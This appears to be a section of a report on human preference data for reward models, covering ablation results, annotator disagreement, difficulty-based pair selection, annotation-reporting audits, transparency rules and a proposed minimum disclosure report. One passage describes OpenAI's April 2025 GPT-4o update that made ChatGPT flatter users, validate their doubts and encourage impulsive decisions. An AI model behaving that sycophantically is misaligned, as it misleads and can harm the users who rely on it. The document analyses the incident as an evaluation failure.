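To compare two kinds of label fairly, a developer needs both kinds for the same responses. HelpSteer2-Preference has both, because its annotators rated each response and also compared the two responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues used it to train reward models from the same starting point, some on the helpfulness ratings and others on the comparisons.

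| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences worked out from the ratings | 92.9 |
| As the 93.7 model, but keeping pairs with wide disagreement | 92.7 |
| The same, also using all annotations and not just the three closest | 92.3 |
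| As the 93.7 model, without prompts that overlap with RewardBench | 93.3 |

Weighting by strength makes a "much better" pair count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With this weighting, preferences did about as well as ratings (92.7 and 93.0). Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded.

Using both kinds of label raised the score to 93.7. The fifth row controls for the extra round of training, which could have caused the increase on its own. In that run, the model also had a second round, but on preferences derived from the ratings it had already seen. Its score did not rise, which suggests that the direct comparisons contained new information.

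The next two rows test the outlier filter. The filter raises kappa almost automatically, so a training experiment is better evidence for it than a rise in agreement. Keeping the 10% of pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score by 1 point, even though the model had more data. Restoring the outlying annotations lowered it by another 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues give one score per row and no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to tell whether differences of this size are meaningful. In the last row, removing the 42 prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with RewardBench, about 0.4% of the total, also changed the score by 0.4. Those few prompts may have mattered a great deal, but it seems more likely that scores vary by that much by chance. If so, the outlying annotations may have made no difference.

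Each row's score is also the highest of up to 12, because the team tried three learning rates and evaluated up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench. If random error had a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the 12 scores were independent, the highest would exceed a typical one by about 0.8 points. Versions saved from one run are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller. It affects every row, but the 93.7 model has a further advantage because the team chose it as the baseline for being their best, so any luck in its score would tend to put it ahead of its own ablations.

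RewardBench may also give filtered data an advantage, since the benchmark and the filter both favour pairs with a clear winner. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, filtering generally made reward models less accurate. The two projects differed in task, model, filter and test, so their results don't contradict each other, but the HelpSteer2-Preference result doesn't show that filtering helps in general.

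### Curation against scale

Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People checked a small part of the collection, and AI models guided by those human labels checked much of the rest. On an early version with 16 million pairs, the team compared training on checked and unchecked data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the first small model, while adding checked pairs kept raising the score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the early version, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

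That comparison changes the whole checking process at once, so Liu and colleagues filtered one batch of unchecked pairs in different ways to see which part mattered. Filtering by AI models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 point, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. When the AI models were given similar pairs that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than without them.

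This looks like strong support for human judgement, but another experiment complicates it. The team had the same annotators work under three set-ups:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

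People working unaided added 0.4 points, not much more than AI models did. The large gain came when they had tools and a protocol with steps such as looking up facts and having code executed. Most earlier preference datasets came from people who had no such help.

Each set-up used a different subset of pairs. Liu and colleagues checked in advance whether the three subsets gave similar models, and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is smaller than that, so it may be due to which pairs they received. The 3.2-point gain is too large to explain this way.

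All of these filtering tests cover the first of eight rounds. The team considered it infeasible to repeat the whole process with parts removed, because each round depends on the previous one and annotation is slow. An effect in round one may be larger or smaller by round eight.

### Does preserving disagreement reduce toxicity?

A developer who has several labels per response must decide whether to combine them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested five approaches in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 AI responses on gender-related subjects, about three people per response. The team then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the new outputs from 0 (not toxic) to 1.

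| Treatment of the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average them | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating per response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

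The second column suggests that the amount of training data could explain the results, since the paper's extended version shows that it also differs across the five methods. The count for unanimous responses is an estimate based on the reported disagreement rate of about 85%. A model trained on 260 labels would probably do worse than one trained on 5,475, regardless of what annotators thought of each other's views.

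Three of the methods leave one label per response, which makes them a fairer comparison. Among these, averaging did far better than majority voting, so the volume of data alone can't explain the results. But averaging merges three people's ratings into one number, so a minority view shifts that number and the disagreement itself is lost. Averaging may do better because it records how toxic a response seemed, which a majority vote partly discards. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the methods may produce different numbers of ties and so different numbers of usable pairs.

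Training on one rating per response worked almost as well as training on the majority vote, but much less well than training on every rating. More ratings clearly helped, but the single-rating dataset is roughly the full dataset cut to a third of its size, so the gain could have come from the extra opinions or just from the extra training examples. The researchers could have tested this by repeating each single rating three times. If a model trained on those copies matched the one trained on every rating, the extra opinions would have contributed nothing.

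The outcome measure is also narrow, because a model that gives bland, empty answers will score well on toxicity. Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgements and agreed with 85% of them, which supports the toxicity scores but does not show whether the answers were useful.

### Easy pairs, hard pairs and a hidden third factor

Researchers disagree about whether reward models learn more from pairs with an obvious winner or from close calls. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that four models trained on two datasets all did better without difficult pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead reports better results from the 10% of pairs to which a model gave the most similar scores.

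The two papers measure difficulty differently. *Principled Data Selection* ranks pairs by validation loss, the penalty that a trained model incurs on a pair it has not seen. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair whose two responses score equally has a loss of 0.69, and a pair that the model gets right by 3 points has a loss of 0.05. If the annotator mislabeled that second pair, its loss would be 3.05. By this measure, the hardest pairs in a dataset include many easy pairs with the wrong label, and close calls rank below them.

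Removing "hard" pairs by loss therefore also removes mislabelled ones, which may explain the improvement. The paper's results suggest this, since difficult pairs did more harm in a version of UltraFeedback known to contain wrong labels than in a cleaner dataset. A method that selects pairs by the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, would treat a mislabelled pair with a large gap as easy and not select it. Two teams could therefore both report testing difficulty on the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

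In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from such confounding factors. They assumed access to an "oracle", a reward model whose scores count as correct by definition, so a small gap in scores means a close call, not a labelling mistake. Easier pairs gave consistently better results with three training methods, especially for smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. The advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the scores.

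This is the cleanest of the three designs, and its results favour training on easy pairs. It is clean because it replaces human annotators with an oracle, which assigns a single preference to each pair. In human data, however, the close calls include questions on which groups of people hold opposite views. A reward model trained only on easy pairs could score well on benchmarks without learning anything about those questions.

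### Changes that look safe one at a time

Ablations usually remove one component at a time, so they can miss effects that appear only in combination. OpenAI encountered such an effect in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

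OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company often tests many small training changes independently and then combines them. The update it describes combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a form of human feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

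OpenAI published no figures for the separate changes, but invented ones show how this can happen. Say the sycophantic share of a model's answers is as follows:

| | Without user ratings | With user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the memory change** | 5% | 6% |
| **With the memory change** | 6% | 20% |

Each change adds 1 point when tested alone, so a developer would expect a rate of 7% with both, but the actual rate is 20%. Adding the user ratings to the old model raises the rate by 1 point, while removing them from the new model lowers it by 14, so their measured contribution depends on which model is used for the test.

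Seeing the whole pattern requires testing all four combinations. Each further change doubles the number of combinations, so five changes would need 32 models. A smaller test needs only seven models: the old version, the version with all five changes, and five versions that each leave out one change. It would have exposed the problem in the table, though it can miss more complicated ones.

The more basic failure was that none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The evaluations it did run generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results. An ablation of every component could also have missed the problem if it was scored on the same tests.

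### Which benchmark, and at what cost

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much the assessment of a dataset can depend on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained the Llama assistant directly on preferences, once on the annotators' comparisons and once on preferences derived from the older ratings.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Annotators' comparisons | Derived from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (out of 10) | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.61 |
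| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |

The annotators' comparisons beat the derived preferences on all three, so collecting them was probably worthwhile. It is less clear whether either dataset improved the assistant. Both raised the MT Bench score and lowered the Arena Hard score, though the drop for the annotators' comparisons is about the size of the margin of error. The team also used MT Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which would favour the MT Bench scores.

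All three benchmarks use GPT-4 models as judges, which matters most when the control is a set of AI labels. The team's best reward model scored 5.7 points below a competitor on RewardBench's category of hard conversations. The two models were within about 2 points of each other where people had supplied the correct answers, but the gap was 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. The competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgements. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4, AI labels could therefore beat human ones just because they match GPT-4's judgements more closely.

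Liu and colleagues also warn against relying on RewardBench alone. Among 31 leading open models, improvements in RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. Their paper instead averages scores from several benchmarks. This helps, but an average can hide a drop on the benchmark that matters to a particular user.

Wang and colleagues report that training one preference-based reward model took 8 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, NVIDIA's standard hardware for such work at the time. Training the assistant with REINFORCE took another 64 hours. For the invented release, three runs with real labels and three with shuffled ones would take 48 machine-hours for the reward models alone, or 432 with the assistants included. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1,150 or $10,400. The 10,000 labels would cost $5,000 at the earlier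 rate of $0.50 each.

These figures are for a 70-billion-parameter model, and smaller models are much cheaper. Shen and colleagues found that UltraFeedback was still the best of their four datasets for chat on smaller models. But dissimilar responses helped only their smallest model, and Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs also depended on model size. A developer can run all seven controls on small models, then repeat at full size the one or two comparisons that most directly support the claim about the dataset.

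## What is reported today, and the case for and against requiring more

Most of the evidence in the previous sections is available because some developers chose to publish it. Two audits of research papers show how often authors do so. Both cover language research in general, of which preference data is only a small part.

### What research papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers papers published from 2018 to 2025 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language processing. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to record up to 26 details about each of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. To check the model, they coded 72 tasks by hand, with at least two people per paper, and settled their differences by discussion. The model matched the settled codes 79.9% of the time (alpha 0.61),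 while two people coding separately matched each other 79.2% of the time (alpha 0.59).

Authors usually report how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks), what expertise the annotators had (86.5%) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). Far fewer report details that help a reader judge the labels. Only 34.1% released guidelines complete enough to repeat the work, 24.0% gave the annotators' language proficiency, and 18.7% mentioned any training. The figure for guidelines is rough because the human coders often disagreed about which guidelines qualified (alpha of 0.33).

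Counts in the paper's appendix show that authors named an agreement statistic for 1,062 of the 2,667 tasks, or 40%. Some of the others did not need one, because only one person labelled each item or annotators wrote text instead of choosing labels. Leaving out all 303 writing tasks would raise the share to at most 45%. The coders agreed well on this detail (alpha of 0.82), so it is one of the audit's more reliable results.

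Only 353 of the tasks asked people to compare or rank items, as is done to collect preference data. The researchers also found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and they warn that authors who mention annotation there may document it better than most.

The earlier audit by Klie and colleagues found that 52% of the dataset papers that used human annotators reported agreement figures. This rate is higher than the newer audit's, probably because the earlier audit focused on datasets. The newer audit also found that authors documented annotation better when they were building a dataset than when they were evaluating a model's outputs. Developers of chat assistants use people for both purposes, and a claim that people prefer the new assistant relies on evaluation, which is less well documented.

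Klie and colleagues also list common errors in published agreement figures. Some papers used Cohen's kappa although more than two people had labelled each item, and some reported a correlation, which ignores constant differences in strictness. About 11% of the papers with an agreement measure gave only the raw percentage. Some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". None of the papers gave a confidence interval, although 91 of the figures came from a subset of the data, with a median of 200 items. For balanced forced choices with 73% agreement, 200 pairs give a kappa of 0.46, plus or minus 0.12.

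Even fewer authors check whether the labels are right. In the same audit, 18% reported an error rate. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from their dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked every item and found 23.9%. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap, since 300 items give an interval of roughly 4% to 10%, although Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples. The later team must have applied a stricter standard or noticed errors that the creators missed, which is a reason to have outsiders do the checking.

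### Whether the 2022 checklist helped

Since 2022, authors submitting to ACL conferences have had to complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, a form with questions about data, annotators and experiments. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that its authors reported. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and modestly in 2022, then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement when the checklist became mandatory.

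This is weak evidence against checklists. With only four years of earlier data, nobody can say how long the rise would have continued without a checklist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had also introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may already have changed their habits.

The individual details are more informative than the overall score. The next table gives the share of tasks with each detail, calculated from the audit's counts.

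| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | On the ACL checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | Yes |
| Usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | Yes, under demographics |
| Recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% | Yes |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | No |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% | No |
| Name of an agreement statistic | 34.5% | 42.0% | No |
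| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Filtering of labels | 28.1% | 23.9% | No |

All four details on the checklist were reported more often, with pay rising most. Some of the other five were too, but two were reported less often: annotators per item and filtering, both essential for interpreting a kappa. The drop in filtering may mean only that fewer teams filtered their labels. Still, the pattern suggests that authors report more when they are asked specific questions, and the checklist has no question about agreement.

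### What AI developers disclose

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. He names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent releases of such data. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a count, but broader surveys have found similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full release is possible.

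The best measure of companies' transparency in general is an annual index that scores them on 100 indicators. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

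Part of the fall comes from stricter indicators. According to the index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this edition was the first to change the indicators, and it set a higher standard for several of them. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

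Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship model. Meta's Llama 2 report had included agreement figures for the people who compared finished models, so readers can learn less about human judgement from the newer release.

### What the current rules cover

Conference rules bind only authors who want to publish there, but two laws apply more widely. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. California's AB 2013, also from 2024, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians.

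| Rule | Agreement statistics | Corpus description | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL checklist | No | Instructions, recruitment, pay and demographics | No, but authors must say whether results come from one run or several |
| NeurIPS checklist | No | Instructions, pay and documentation of new datasets | No, but it covers error bars |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | No | Origin, selection and cleaning of data | No, but providers must explain key design choices |
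| EU AI Act, public summary | No | Main sources of training content | No |
| California AB 2013 | No | Sources, approximate size, types of label and any cleaning | No |

All five cover part of the corpus description, but none requires an agreement statistic or an ablation. Authors can also answer "no" to a question on the conference checklists and give a reason.

The EU's technical documentation is the most detailed of the legal duties, but it goes to regulators on request. Companies that build on the model receive a separate set of information, and the public sees only the summary. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the technical documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. AB 2013 requires public disclosure that covers fine-tuning, but only in a "high-level summary". A developer could apparently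 comply by stating that it used several hundred thousand preference labels, without saying who gave them or under what instructions.

Neither law applies to a university that releases a preference dataset but no model. Yet other developers may train on that dataset for years, and they would need its documentation most.

Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models score slightly higher on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to matters such as usage policies, so the code has not yet made training data noticeably more open.

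### The argument for a requirement

Suppose a rule said that anyone who releases a human-feedback dataset, or advertises a model on the strength of one, must publish evidence of all three kinds. The rule would set no minimum score. The case for it has five premises:

1. People outside the project rely on the dataset, either by training on it or by using models that others have trained on it.
2. They cannot judge it without knowing how far annotators agreed, what the corpus contains and what the labels contributed, and no one of these can stand in for another.
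3. The developer can supply this evidence much more cheaply than anyone else can reconstruct it.
4. Most developers will not supply it voluntarily.
5. A rule would produce honest and usable evidence, at a cost below its benefit.

The first premise is clearly true of public datasets. It is less clearly true of data that a company keeps private, since outsiders then have access only to the finished model. The earlier sections support the second premise with examples of annotators who agree on wrong answers and of gains that remain when the labels are random.

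The third argument is strongest for information that can be lost. Only NVIDIA and its contractor could have reported that agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings was 0.465 before they filtered the data. If a developer discards the original labels and doesn't record the figure, later researchers can only pay for new labels from different people. The argument is weakest for ablations, because anyone with the dataset and enough computing power can run them, although it is easier for the developer, which already has the training set-up and settings.

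The audits and the index support the fourth premise. Developers also have a reason not to publish raw agreement figures. A company that publishes a raw kappa of 0.49 looks worse than a competitor that publishes only a filtered 0.89, even if its annotators were just as careful. If every developer had to publish the raw figure, doing so would put a company at less of a disadvantage.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth premise. The ACL checklist produced no clear jump in reporting, but it is a weak test of a rule requiring specific numbers, because it has no question about agreement and accepts "no" as an answer.

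### Objections

Klie and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on at least 500 items, which gives a margin of about 0.05 around a kappa of 0.8. Preference data needs about 1,200 pairs for the same margin at 73% agreement, a typical figure for forced choices. A second label for each pair would cost $600 at the earlier rate of $0.50 per label, or 12% of the $5,000 that the invented release's 10,000 labels cost. Most of the corpus description takes only the time to write it down.

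Ablations are a bigger burden for small projects. The full shuffled-label test described earlier would cost about $10,400, twice the price of the labels. That is about 2% of a smaller commercial contract for preference data, which Lambert puts at around $500,000. A single rule for projects of both sizes would be unfair, so the size of the required test should depend on the size of the project.

More worryingly, a rule could discourage people from collecting human data at all. Lambert reports that many new projects already use AI feedback or existing reward models to avoid the effort. A rule that covered only human labels would give projects another reason to do this, so it should cover AI labels too. For AI labels, Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest reporting details such as the exact model and version, the prompts and the sampling settings.

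One argument against requiring more disclosure is trade secrecy. Annotation instructions for a commercial assistant may include many pages of detailed priorities and difficult cases, which in effect describe the product its maker wants. A competitor who obtained them could save months of work. Suppliers' contracts may also prevent disclosure. Lambert says their default terms often prohibit a buyer from releasing the data.

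These are good reasons to protect the instructions and the data, but a competitor learns little from a kappa, a sample size or the share of labels removed. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, though in 2022 it had fewer rivals. If the instructions are sensitive, a company could publish a summary and show the full text to a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality, much as the EU already handles technical documentation. Contract terms are easier to change, because suppliers would have to adapt if all their customers faced the same rule.

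IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but not that the makers of the leading chat assistants could do so without greater commercial harm. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies score much higher on the index than those that sell to consumers.

**Annotator privacy.** Developers can merge small groups and restrict access to personal details, as described earlier, but these measures protect information only after it has been collected. They don't help annotators who never wanted to give it to an employer. A rule that required reporting political orientation, for example, would lead suppliers to create records that would not otherwise exist. Authors report political orientation for only 15 of the 2,667 tasks.

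Detailed reporting can also expose annotators. As an example of comprehensive reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce the description of a project in which 14 freelancers, most of them Indonesian, labelled comments for online attacks. The description lists the annotators' ethnicities, including several that only one person held, along with the group's ages and genders. A colleague could probably recognise some of them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also caution in the paper that nobody should collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

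The rule should be narrowed to meet this objection but kept, because agreement statistics, instructions and ablations contain no personal details. Developers should collect demographics only where they are likely to affect the labels, with the annotators' consent, and publish them only for groups large enough to keep individuals from being identified.

If funders and customers compare kappas, developers will raise their scores by deleting the pairs on which annotators disagreed. This would make the data worse, because the deleted pairs include close calls and minority views. Twenty-nine of the dataset papers in Klie and colleagues' audit already report removing items with low agreement, even without a rule that encourages it.

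The best defence is to require the agreement figure from before any filtering, along with the number of labels removed and the reason. Random clicks have a kappa of zero before filtering but can reach 0.83 after filters like those used for HelpSteer. Developers could still cheat by testing agreement on easy pairs, letting annotators confer, or telling them to choose the longer response when unsure. Requiring a random sample prevents developers from picking easy pairs, if somebody can verify how they drew it. Publishing the instructions would reveal any rule about choosing longer responses. Conferring is the hardest to detect from outside, and an auditor would probably need to interview annotators to find it.

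In subjective tasks, if a question divides the public evenly, annotators who accurately represent public opinion will have a kappa near zero. A rule that used agreement as a measure of quality would penalise developers for recording that division accurately, and might lead them to avoid contested subjects.

That argument would be decisive against requiring a minimum score, but not against reporting the score, because readers who don't know how much annotators disagreed can't tell a contested question from a settled one. Developers should also report repeated labels, which help separate firm differences of opinion from guessing. If researchers were omitting agreement scores out of concern for minority views, we would also expect them to preserve those views in their data. But in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit, researchers kept the spread of labels in 14 tasks and took a majority vote in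 336.

Users care about the assistant rather than the labels, and an assistant can turn out well despite flawed labels, or badly despite excellent ones if training goes wrong. A developer who tests the assistant thoroughly therefore seems to have better evidence than any kappa could provide.

This is largely right for a company that never releases its data, because users will learn more from independent tests of the finished model than from an agreement figure. But tests find only the faults that testers look for, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed. Test results are also weaker evidence if the model trained on the test questions, and no company on the transparency index adequately discloses whether that happened. A company that wants to use its benchmark scores as proof would first have to disclose this, which is part of a corpus description.

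The objection fails for released datasets. Their users will train different models for different purposes, and the developer's benchmark score may depend little on the labels, so the case for requiring public disclosure is strong. The case is weaker for closed models, where disclosure to regulators or auditors may be enough unless the company makes public claims about its human feedback.

### A minimum report

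The following report does not require a minimum score. If a developer hasn't measured something, the entry should read "not measured", so readers don't have to guess whether the result was bad or missing.

| Evidence | Every release | Large projects also |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | At least two independent labels on 500 or more random items (all of them in a smaller dataset), before any filtering; the statistic, its interval and the table of counts | Repeated items to measure each annotator's consistency; agreement by subject and language |
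| Filtering | The number of labels and items removed, the rule for removing them, and agreement before and after | The removed labels, and a training run without the filter |
| Correctness | The error rate in a random sample that somebody with relevant knowledge has checked, with the sample size | A check by people from outside the project |
| Corpus | Sources and dates of prompts, models that wrote the responses, languages, subjects, exclusions, and overlap with any benchmark cited | Tables that cross subject with language |
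| Annotators | How many, how recruited, trained and paid, and their full instructions | Backgrounds in large groups, where relevant and safe |
| Contribution | A comparison of real and shuffled labels on a small model, with at least three runs each, or "not measured" | The same comparison at full size, and runs with each main subset removed |

For the invented release, the first two entries might report that two people independently labelled 1,200 random pairs and agreed on 73%, for a kappa of 0.46 (interval 0.41 to 0.51). The company then removed 3,000 of its 13,000 pairs because annotators disagreed about them, and kappa on the remaining 10,000 was 0.85. The last entry would report that the assistant gained 6 points over the starting model, and that the annotators' choices contributed 2 of those points, plus or minus 2.3.
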